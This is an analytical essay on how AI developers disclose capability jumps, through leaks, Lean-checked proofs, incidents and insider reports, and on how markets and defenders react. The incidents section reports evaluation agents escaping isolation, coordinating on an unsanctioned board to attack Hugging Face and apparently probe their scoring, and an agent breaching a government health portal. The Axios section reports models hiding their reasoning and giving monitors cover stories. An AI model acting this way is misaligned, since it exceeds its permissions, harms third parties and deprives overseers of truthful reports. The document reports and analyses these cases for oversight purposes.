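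The leaked draft mostly matched the April announcement, including the model's name, its hacking skill and the plan to start with defenders. It left out the number of flaws and the names of the partners. In April, Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The release plan also differed, either because Anthropic had changed it or because it had not settled it when it wrote the draft. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as too expensive for general release and said it was working to make it more efficient. By April, it did not plan to release this model generally, largely because the model could be used to hack other people's software.

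Several groups had known about the model before either date. By April 7, many partners had been using it for several weeks, and Anthropic had also provided it to outside testers, including government organisations. The public had less information, because the most capable model in Anthropic's latest published risk report was still Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and released Fable 5 a week later.

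There is no public evidence that the leak brought the announcement forward. The draft was laid out as a web page with a publication date, so Anthropic was close to announcing the model anyway.

### Proofs from models nobody else can use

A mathematical proof is unusually good evidence of what an unreleased model can do, because outsiders can check it without access to the model. If the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, they don't need to trust the developer's mathematicians either. Developers began using proofs this way in 2026.

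OpenAI's first attempt of the year shows how hard it is to check proofs by hand. On February 14, it published attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians, using an internal model that was still in training. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct. It had also thought its attempt at the second problem was likely to be correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI also acknowledged that its staff had suggested strategies to the model and, for some problems, had picked the best of several attempts. Readers who know this can give the results less weight, as the experiments on selective evidence suggest they should.

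In early August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, which the company described as its next major model. Each result came with a Lean certificate, and OpenAI said the computing needed to find all the solutions cost roughly $2,000. This time the complaints were about academic standards rather than errors. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes one mathematician, Fournier-Facio, who wanted OpenAI held to the same standards as everyone else in the field. The company replied that it was meeting those standards and would make small updates to the paper.

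Progress then sped up greatly. OpenAI began training another internal model on August 28 and announced on September 8 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By September 21, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the same model had resolved more than 100 open problems. The pace surprised the company's mathematicians and led staff to debate how to inform the field so that it could prepare.

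On September 29, the independent advisory group that OpenAI was consulting asked AI labs to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the group warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". The group also wanted labs to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. A week later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the company had drawn on the group's advice.

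OpenAI had followed that advice only in part. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate but only ten came with prompts. It put the average cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI also revealed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Readers could therefore work out that the 372 successes represented a success rate of about 9 percent, well below the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

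OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The address of one withdrawn paper contains the date September 18. If the model wrote it then, the mistake went uncorrected inside the company for 18 days and was caught less than a day after publication. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. In total, 17 papers, or about 2 percent, had known problems.

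The papers left out some of what outsiders needed to judge the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), drawing on Scientific American's reporting, recounts that the Navier–Stokes solution had taken 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing, whereas almost all of the October results came from a single agent and a single prompt. That drop in cost within a month is arguably a bigger jump than any one theorem. The proofs don't show it, so readers still have to rely on OpenAI's account.

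One of the October results proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. Forty-five days later, on November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. According to Mills, Alpöge had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

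That left no doubt about the theorem, but the model's share of the work is harder to establish, because a Lean file contains the finished argument but doesn't record who suggested which step. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Mathematical proofs can serve as public evidence of a capability only because they are safe to publish. A developer whose model writes attacks on browsers can't safely post the attacks as evidence, and a developer whose model can design a pathogen can show even less. For such capabilities, outsiders depend on cryptographic hashes, flaws that have already been fixed, or an evaluator with access to the model.

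### Incidents as disclosure

An incident may reveal a capability to its victim before the developer decides to tell anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

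The public could not have learned from hacking test scores that agents would organise themselves in this way. The break-in was evidence of the models' abilities and of what they would do without being asked. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may have taken some of those three months to notice the breach. For the rest of that time, the government, which had the strongest claim to be told, could not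 check its systems for damage or warn anyone else. The usual arguments for delay do not apply here, because the government needed to know what had happened on its own system, not how OpenAI had built the agent.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A batch published months later helps researchers find patterns, but it is of little use to a victim or to another company about to run a similar evaluation.

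### The November 2026 report from insiders

Mills's article for Axios appeared on November 24, four days after the Riemann proof. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a cover story instead. Staff disagreed about whether to release such models and even whether to train new ones. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

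The article has enough sources that its claims are unlikely to be invented. Outsiders could also partly confirm the claim about the models' power, because the proofs had already shown that both companies had stronger models than they sold. They had much less evidence for the claims about control. The article names no model and gives no test result or date, so a reader can't tell whether a model hid its reasoning once in a thousand runs or half the time.

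Neither company gave Axios figures that would have settled this. An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

### The cases compared

In the table, the third column counts from the earliest date that the developer or a reporter has made public.

| Case | Who knew before the public | How long the developer had known | Evidence | Wrong or missing | What the developer did next |
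|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*, November 2023 | Staff; possibly the board | Unclear, perhaps weeks | Two unnamed sources | No results; another source denied the letter | Acknowledged the project to staff |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | Outside testers | Unclear | Benchmark scores | Released version scored lower | Released o3 after 117 days |
| OpenAI olympiad result, July 19, 2025 | An olympiad board member | Days | Proofs graded by former medallists | No official certification | Held the model back for months |
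| Google olympiad result, July 21, 2025 | Olympiad organisers | Days | Officially certified score | Few details of the method | Planned access for trusted testers |
| Mythos leak, March 26, 2026 | Early-access customers, outside testers | 30 days of internal use | Anthropic's own draft | No count of flaws; release plan later different | Confirmed the model that day |
| Mythos announcement, April 7, 2026 | The same groups, and readers of the leak | 42 days of internal use | Fixed flaws, hashes, system card | Details of unfixed flaws | Gave partners access; released a successor in June |
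| Medicare breach, June 2026 | OpenAI | Up to three months before the government knew | The breach itself | Timely notice to the victim | Published 19 cases of misbehaviour by October |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unclear | The attack; METR's investigation | Any warning beforehand | Called it a warning shot; tightened monitoring |
| 722 manuscripts, October 6, 2026 | Advisers; the public knew of some results | At most 39 days from the start of training | Papers, 42% of results fully checked in Lean | Three papers withdrawn; most prompts | Kept the model internal while preparing a release |
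| Riemann proof, November 20, 2026 | Anthropic staff | Unclear | Proof checked in Lean | The model's exact share of the work | Kept the research version internal |
| Axios report, November 24, 2026 | Staff at both companies | Unclear | More than two dozen unnamed sources | Models, results and dates | Described safety measures without giving results |

### What leaks cost and what they add

A leak's accuracy depends mostly on the kind of material that leaks. The Mythos draft was the company's own text, written for publication, so it was about as reliable as the announcement it became. The Q* story relied on at least two people's memories of a letter that may not have existed, and the alarming part did not hold up. The Axios report had many witnesses but no documents, so its reliability falls between the other two.

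Planned announcements also contained errors. OpenAI's December scores for o3 overstated the released product's performance, and the company misjudged one of its First Proof attempts and withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts. But outsiders had access to the material needed to find most of these errors. Mathematicians could read the faulty proof, and testers could run the released o3. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI could examine Q* to correct the story about it, and the company did not correct the story in public.

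Anthropic lost only a little control over its disclosure in March. It had planned to announce the model and its defensive programme together, but attackers and rivals learned of the model twelve days before the programme launched. They did not learn of any particular flaw. If the store had contained the model's vulnerability reports, nearly all of which described unfixed flaws, the same wrong setting could have caused a wave of attacks. The harm from a leak therefore depends less on how early it comes than on whether the developer keeps dangerous details separate from its news. A developer can write a launch announcement on an ordinary website system, but it should store exploits well away from such systems.

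The leak gave the public twelve days' notice of a model that was very good at hacking. A security team with no access to the model could have used that time to install overdue updates or argue for a larger budget, but it had no list of flaws to work from. The leak also let outsiders compare Anthropic's draft with what it published, which companies rarely allow. Both contained the warnings about hackers. This is modest evidence that the company had not been hiding a more frightening assessment, though it had written the draft for the public too.

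The Axios report also gave the public information it would probably never have had otherwise. A developer writing an announcement has little reason to mention that its own staff think a model is unsafe, or that they distrust the executives who will decide whether to release it. For oversight, this information may matter more than a benchmark score. A regulator that hears of such a dispute knows what to ask for, even if the sources are wrong about the details. However, worried employees have more reason than contented ones to call a reporter, so these sources are not a random sample of staff.

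### How long silence is likely to last

A developer that plans to keep quiet must allow for the chance that the news gets out first. Suppose the risk of a leak is the same at every moment, at a rate λ per month. The probability that a secret survives for t months is then

S(t) = e^(−λt).

At an assumed leak rate of 10 percent a month, a developer has about a 55 percent chance (e^(−0.6)) of keeping a capability jump secret for six months and a 30 percent chance of keeping it secret for a year. (Counting in whole months, the six-month figure is 0.9^6, or 53 percent.) If the developer plans to announce after six months, the jump stays secret for an average of (1 − e^(−0.6))/0.1, or about 4.5 months, until it leaks or is announced.

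The rate is an assumption, and the number of people who know is likely to change it. If each of them has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the secret in a given month, independently of the others, the results are as follows:

| People who know | Leak rate per month | Chance that six months of silence survives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 500 | 0.50 | 5% |

A company that gives a model to all its engineers thus can't plan on keeping a result to itself for half a year, the way a small research team can. The developers most able to stay silent are those that restrict the model to a few people, so they also have fewer staff who could notice a danger and object.

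Incidents further shorten the time a capability jump stays secret. If there is also a 5 percent monthly risk that the model does something outside the company that exposes the jump, the two rates add up to 0.15 per month, and the chance of keeping the jump secret for six months falls to 41 percent.

These figures suggest a rule for deciding when to stop waiting. Let b be what another month of preparation is worth, for example because maintainers can fix more flaws, and let c be how much worse a leak would be than announcing now. Over a short time, waiting gains b and risks an expected loss of λc, so the developer should wait only while

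b > λc.

At a rate of 0.1, waiting another month is justified only if it is worth more than a tenth of the damage a leak would do. The benefit b usually falls as the most urgent work gets done, and λ rises as more people join in. Briefing maintainers in confidence raises λ because it adds people who might talk, but it also lowers c with every flaw they fix.

The leak rate is unlikely to be constant. Mythos leaked through its launch materials, and preparing an announcement means writing drafts, briefing partners and uploading files. The risk may therefore be highest in the last weeks before the planned date, when an early leak harms the developer least. At a constant 10 percent a month, the chance of a leak within the model's first 30 days of internal use would have been only about 9 percent. One case isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic was unlucky or the true rate is higher.

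### The secrets that nobody has heard of

The known cases don't show how often developers keep capability jumps secret, because all of those cases became public. A developer may have found a jump, told nobody, and included the capability in a later release without saying when it first appeared, and another may still be keeping a jump secret.

This omission also distorts what outsiders infer from the cases they can see. Suppose developers keep 20 jumps secret for six months each and never announce them, with a leak rate of 10 percent a month. Outsiders would hear of about nine through leaks, on average 2.7 months after the secret began, and would never learn of the other eleven. From those nine, they would conclude that secrets last less than three months on average. Yet at this leak rate, half of all secrets would still be unleaked after nearly seven months if developers kept them indefinitely.

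The cases that never became public probably also differ in kind from those that did. Alarming capabilities are probably overrepresented among the leaks, since staff may be more willing to talk about them. Proofs appear in the table because companies are proud of them and can publish them safely, whereas developers get no such credit for a model's skill at designing pathogens. Incidents become known when the victim notices or the developer admits them, so the most skilful break-ins are the least likely to be listed. The cases also don't show whether leaks or announcements made rivals race harder, since nobody can observe what those rivals would have done otherwise.

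Developers could easily fill part of this gap by publishing, with each release, the date they first observed each major capability. Anthropic's February 24 and OpenAI's August 28 are the kind of dates needed, but they can't be compared directly because the first marks the start of internal use and the second the start of training. A list of every model, including those a company chose never to release, would let researchers estimate how often capability jumps stay secret. Rivals would learn little they could still use, because the dates would be published only afterwards.

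## What market prices show about AI announcements

Prices should move when investors learn of a capability jump that changes what they expect from the economy or from particular companies. Economists have studied dozens of AI model releases since late 2022 and found that bond and share prices do move around them, though often before the release and for reasons still in dispute.

### How an event study works

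An event study compares what a price did around a dated event with what it would probably have done otherwise. The researcher first measures how far a share usually moves when the whole market moves by 1 percent. This number is the share's beta, β. In the simplest version,

expected return = β × market return.

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a chosen run of days, called the event window.

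Suppose a security company has a beta of 1.2, and on day 0 an AI developer announces a model that finds software flaws.

| Day | Market | Company | Expected | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5% | +0.1% | +0.6% | −0.5% |
| 0 | −1.0% | −6.0% | −1.2% | −4.8% |
| +1 | +0.5% | +1.4% | +0.6% | +0.8% |

A market-wide decline accounts for 1.2 points of the 6 percent fall that a newspaper would report for day 0. The cumulative abnormal return over the three days is −4.5 percent.

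Whether this could be chance depends on how much the share moves on ordinary days. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percent, the fall on day 0 is 2.4 standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. A longer window captures news that leaks early or that investors absorb slowly, but it also adds noise. Over n days, the standard deviation grows to 2√n percent, so the three-day figure is only 1.3 standard deviations from zero and could easily be chance. Over 31 days, the standard deviation would be about 11 percent, too large to detect an effect of 4.5 percent.

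Averaging over many events reduces the noise, from 11 percent for a single event to about 2 percent for 30 unrelated events with 31-day windows. But other news can still bias the average if it tends to arrive when the events do. The windows of closely spaced events also overlap. If two releases come three days apart, one bad day can fall in both windows, and a simple average then counts it twice. A regression can divide that day's movement between the two releases, but usually only by assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up.

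Prices also respond only to what investors did not already expect. If a release will raise a company's value from 100 to 110 and investors are 80 percent sure it is coming, the shares already trade at 108 and rise only 1.9 percent when it is released.

### Government bonds around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies US government bonds. A share price depends on both expected profits and how much investors value future money. A government bond pays a fixed amount, so its yield, the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, mainly reflects how much investors value future money. If investors expect AI to transform the economy, the yield should react even though the bond has nothing to do with AI.

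The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. For a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, a fall of that size raises the price by about 3 percent.

Andrews and Farboodi tested how often chance alone would produce such a fall by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. The real fall was unusual in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, even after a correction for testing many maturities at once (p = 0.039), but not in a window of 30 days on either side (p = 0.132). In a second test, they shifted the bond data forwards and backwards in time but kept the release dates fixed, to allow for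 the possibility that companies time their releases in response to each other. The results were weaker, with corrected p-values of 0.080 and 0.150. The evidence for an effect is therefore fairly good in the short window and weak in the long one.

Yields fell mainly around releases that moved forecasts of general AI earlier. Andrews and Farboodi took these forecasts from Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events. For 17 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of a general AI system moved earlier, and for the other 13 it moved later. Yields fell significantly around the first group (corrected p = 0.007 in the short window) but not around the second. Yields also tended to fall more when the forecast moved earlier by a larger amount, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 for ten-year bonds. In the longer window, this correlation drops to 0.15 and is no longer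 significant. The forecast changes cover the same weeks as the yield changes, so they also reflect any other AI news that reached forecasters in that time.

The result also depends on which models count as events. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, for a sample of 23 open and 24 closed models. By 15 trading days after a release, 30-year yields had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points for closed models and risen by 11 to 15 for open ones. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01), although the evidence for the rise after open releases is weaker (p between 0.04 and 0.08). When Björkegren pooled all the models, the effect was close to zero.

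Neither a model's test scores nor its distance from the best model at the time explained the difference. The change in Metaculus forecasts didn't explain it either, which is in some tension with the 17–13 split above. For closed models alone, Björkegren's estimates point in the same direction as Andrews and Farboodi's, but they are extremely imprecise.

Björkegren's results suggest that bond investors care about who can use a model and who will profit from it, not only about what it can do. If they cared only about capability, open and closed models should move yields in the same direction, since the technology is similar. A study of releases may therefore be a poor guide to how investors react when a developer discloses a capability without giving anyone access.

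### Why yields might fall

Economic theory suggests that news of faster AI progress should raise yields. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who think AI may kill them. If they save less, borrowers must offer them a higher return. Yet yields fell, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several possible reasons:

- **Lower expectations.** In a simple model where everyone shares the same prospects, investors must have become gloomier about growth or less expectant of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or limitless abundance. The average release would have cut expected annual growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 or 2.93 points, which Andrews and Farboodi concede is surprisingly large.
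- **Unequal gains.** Maresca (2026) argues that AI may enrich people who own shares while those who buy safe bonds expect to lose income. The bond buyers then save more, even if the economy as a whole grows faster.
- **Saving by the rich.** Caballero (2026) argues that wealthy households save a large part of their gains from AI, which pushes interest rates down.
- **Safer government debt.** Kung and colleagues (2026) argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances. But the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

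None of these explains why yields fell when forecasts moved earlier but did not rise when forecasts moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 "slower" releases were not really bad news. Around them, forecasters' probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the probability was above 95 percent from late 2023 on.

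A fall in bond yields after an AI announcement could mean that bond buyers fear for their wages, that shareholders expect to be rich, or that investors worry less about catastrophe. A government therefore could not tell from the bond market whether the announcement had alarmed people.

### Movements that begin before the release

Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Until then, they had behaved much as they did around random dates. Björkegren also finds some movement in the seven trading days before a release. Either investors learned of the models early, or something else moved the market.

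Trading on confidential access is an unlikely explanation for the fall. Some outsiders did have early access. METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and the American and British AI safety institutes tested o1 before the public could use it. But few people take part in such tests, and the fall begins two or three weeks ahead. A tester who wanted to profit would also be more likely to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia than 20-year government bonds, yet Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 index of large American companies moved about as they did around random dates, apart from brief stretches early in the window.

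Public hints may better explain why yields fall before releases. Björkegren notes that a prediction market on which week GPT-5 would be released began to move four days before the release, and that information about how much better the model would be had been coming out for months. But hints spread over months would not explain why yields start falling at about the same point before each release.

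Earlier releases may also explain some of the movement that looks like anticipation, because 12 of the 30 dates on Andrews and Farboodi's list come within 15 trading days after another one. Their regression corrects for this only if all releases have the same effect, and their split by forecasts suggests that the effects differ.

The results could also be due to chance. They are much stronger in the short window, which Andrews and Farboodi justify partly by noting that most of the movement happens inside it. Choosing a window this way makes an effect easier to find.

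### Which companies gain and lose

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found clearer reactions by comparing companies with each other. They tracked AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 models. The data covered 380 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski measured how closely each company's share price followed growth in AI use, then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth.

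Across 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the most exposed companies outperformed by 1.7 percent between release day and the fifth trading day afterward. Adjusting for other traits known to affect returns, such as company size and recent performance, removes about half of that gap. The remaining 0.9 percent is significant only at the 10 percent level. Reactions to 36 releases by other developers were weaker.

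Here too, prices moved early. Counting from five days before a frontier release, the gap between the most and least exposed companies reached about 3.5 percent, so roughly half of it may have opened before the model came out. Borri and colleagues found that the most exposed companies also did better in weeks without a frontier release. They beat the least exposed by 0.34 percent a week in those weeks, compared with 0.60 percent a week over the whole period. Investors seem to revise their views of AI all the time, not only on release days.

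A company's exposure is not always obvious from its business. AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500, while the chipmaker AMD had one of the lowest.

Two Chinese models show how much the losers can change from one release to the next. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 both came close to the best models of their day. R1, however, cost $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and its developer reported very low training costs. Moonshot AI charged $15 for Kimi K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares what happened to share prices:

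| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | January 20, 2025 | July 16, 2026 |
| Period of the price change | January 24–27 | July 15–17 |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax | no price | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no price | −35.1% |

Broad stock indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 as after Kimi K3. In Taboga's reading, investors took R1's low cost as a sign that AI would need fewer chips, so chipmakers lost the most. Kimi K3 was another good model at the going price. It hurt MiniMax and Zhipu AI, Chinese laboratories that depend on selling models, far more than Alibaba or Tencent, which have many other businesses.

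These are raw returns, and Taboga does not present them as effects of the releases. Both periods fell during earnings season. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again.

An event study that covers only a day or two around a release can miss the market's reaction. DeepSeek's R1 had been public for a week when Nvidia's shares fell on January 27, after figures on the model's use and outside analyses had circulated. Such a study would have missed the largest movement in the table. The essential facts were available to investors on January 20, but they needed someone to work out what those facts meant for chip sales. Investors may also have drawn the wrong conclusion, since demand for AI chips did not decline in the following eighteen months.

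### The Mythos leak and the official announcement

The two disclosures of Claude Mythos Preview, twelve days apart in spring 2026, allow a rough comparison between a leak and a planned announcement. Anthropic was not listed, so the comparison uses the share prices of security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest.

| Trading day | News | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks |
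|---|---|---|---|
| March 27 | First day after the leak | −7% | −6% |
| April 7 | Official announcement | +6.2% | nearly +5% |
| April 9 | Two days later | −7.5% | −3.9% |

The first two rows come from Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* and the third from CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. All figures are raw returns.

On the day after the leak, investors had Anthropic's draft but no test results. Tenable, whose products find weaknesses in customers' systems, was down 8.3 percent that morning, more than its larger competitors (Hargreaves Lansdown, *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details*). This suggests that investors feared AI would replace security products. Analysts doubted that it would. Berenberg said the functions under discussion were not new in principle, and Stephens said a model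 like Mythos might increase threats instead of reducing the need for security (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*).

The official announcement confirmed the hacking skill and gave evidence of it, yet the same shares rose. CrowdStrike had its best day in more than six months, according to Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge*. The most likely reason is that Anthropic named both companies as partners with early access to the model, which the leaked draft had not done. If so, investors were responding more to the partnership than to the capability. Comparing these gains with those of security companies outside the partnership on the same day would help test this explanation.

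The fall on April 9 shows how hard it is to attribute a price move to one piece of news. CRN linked the fall to the Mythos announcement. Investing.com's *Software stocks selloff* (2026) mentioned Mythos along with a new model from Meta, new Anthropic tools for building agents, and comments by the short seller Michael Burry. Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026) added that optimism about a ceasefire between the United States and Iran had limited fears about AI the day before.

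The results also depend on the benchmark. The broad market rose that day, so measured against it, both companies did even worse than the table shows. But a large fund of software shares fell 3.9 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026). If security shares normally move one for one with that fund, CrowdStrike's abnormal return was −3.6 percent and Palo Alto's was zero. Subtracting the sector's fall may also remove part of the effect, because fear of Mythos could have pulled down the whole sector.

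Share prices can fall after planned announcements as well as after leaks. Software shares fell in February 2026 when Anthropic launched tools for legal, sales and marketing work, as Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026) reported. Security shares also fell that month after the company announced a tool that scans code for flaws, according to Inshorts' *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%*. The April 7 rise was the exception among these planned announcements. One leak and one announcement are too few to show whether prices moved because of how the news came out or because of what it contained.

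Investors later changed their minds about what such models mean for security companies. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) tracks an index of 13 security companies that was down 25.6 percent for the year at its April low. By November 2, the index had more than doubled from that low and was up 64.4 percent for the year, while the S&P 500 had gained 10 percent. Privette's explanation is that finding flaws is the easy part, and that companies need more help fixing them as AI finds more. The index holds the same number of shares in each company, so expensive shares count for more, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks contributed 47.4 points of the 64.4 percent gain. Privette cautions that the chart of the index shows when prices moved but does not prove why.

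Good news can lower a share price if investors expected better. CrowdStrike's shares fell 7 percent on June 4 because its forecasts missed very high expectations, even though the Mythos announcement had increased demand for security software, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026).

### The developer's own share price

In the economic models of disclosure, a firm decides what to reveal by considering the effect on its own value. The market studies provide little evidence of this effect for Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither had listed shares in the periods studied. For July 2026, Taboga used futures contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges that let people bet on the two companies' value before they were listed. After Kimi K3 came out, the futures fell by 1.8 percent for Anthropic and 5.0 percent for OpenAI, but they may be traded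 by too few people for their prices to be reliable. Google and Meta are listed, but AI models are only one part of what they sell.

Studies of other products are a partial substitute for evidence on AI announcements. *New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value: Don't Make Promises You Can't Keep* (Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha, 2007) examined companies that announced products before they were ready to sell them. Share prices rose at first only when the company gave specific information about the product. Over the longer run, the gains went to companies that kept investors informed of their progress.

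Specific claims are also the easiest to check later, as happened when the released o3 scored lower than announced. A developer is less likely to fall short of its claims if it discloses what an internal model has already done without promising what customers will get. Anthropic ran little risk of this when it announced Mythos Preview in April, because it promised no general release.

Investors reward early product announcements because they expect sales, so they may not reward early disclosure of a capability that the developer will try to keep customers from using.

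### What prices can reveal about timing

Most of these studies use a model's release as the event date, which may come long after outsiders first heard what the model could do. OpenAI's preview of o3 on December 20, 2024 is not on Andrews and Farboodi's list, and it falls outside the 15-day window of every release on it. The public could first use a Mythos-class model on June 9, 2026, when Fable 5 came out. A window of 30 trading days on either side of that date would begin on April 27, after both the leak and the official announcement. A study using that window would treat the days when investors learned of the jump as ordinary days and compare the release with them, so it could find no effect from a capability that had already moved prices sharply twice.

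The size of a price movement is also a poor measure of how much the news matters to anyone but investors. Björkegren cites a news report that Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in value in January 2025 because a Chinese company said it had built a good model cheaply. Privette puts the loss for security companies after the Mythos announcement at close to $30 billion, about a twentieth as much, although that model could break into every major operating system. Much of either loss may have been a transfer, since customers moving from one company to another change both share prices even when society is no better or worse off.

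A price can also rise because of harm. If AI makes cyberattacks more common, companies must spend more on defence, and security firms earn more. Part of the gain in Privette's index may therefore reflect higher costs for those firms' customers. Other dangers, such as a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, may have no relevant market price.

Prices are more useful for showing when investors learned something and whether a later disclosure told them anything new. If shares move after a leak and hardly at all after the official announcement, the announcement probably added little that mattered to investors. The Mythos announcement clearly did add something, because security shares moved strongly that day in the opposite direction from their move after the leak.

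A better study would date each capability jump from its first public sign and record the leak, preview, limited release and general release separately. Using prices from the minutes around each event would exclude most other news but miss slow reactions like the one to DeepSeek R1, so the study would also need a longer window. It should compare companies that the developer names as partners with similar companies that it doesn't name, because news about partners may hide the reaction to the capability. With enough cases, the study could show whether an early, detailed disclosure spares investors a larger shock later. Finding out whether the disclosure gave a hospital or a water company enough time to update its software would require evidence from those organisations.

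## How rivals and defenders use the time after a disclosure

When a developer discloses a capability jump, rivals can start copying it and the people it threatens can start preparing. Whether a hospital updates its software in time, for example, depends partly on which group is faster. Most of the evidence comes from computer security. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a freely downloadable model came close to the leading models on some hacking tests. By November, open-source maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

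### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

An adaptation buffer is the time society has to prepare between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term for the gap between the best models and the widely available ones. The buffer ends because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls steeply once somebody has reached it, even though training the best model costs more every year. Work that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments can slow the spread of a dangerous capability, but Toner thinks that trying to stop it for good would require ever more invasive controls and would still fail.

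Toner would lengthen the buffer by having developers keep a new model private for a while, which delays wide availability, and test for dangerous skills earlier, which brings the warning forward. During the buffer, governments could train the operators of power grids and water systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define such work as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. Much of it can be done without access to the model, as long as people know what is coming.

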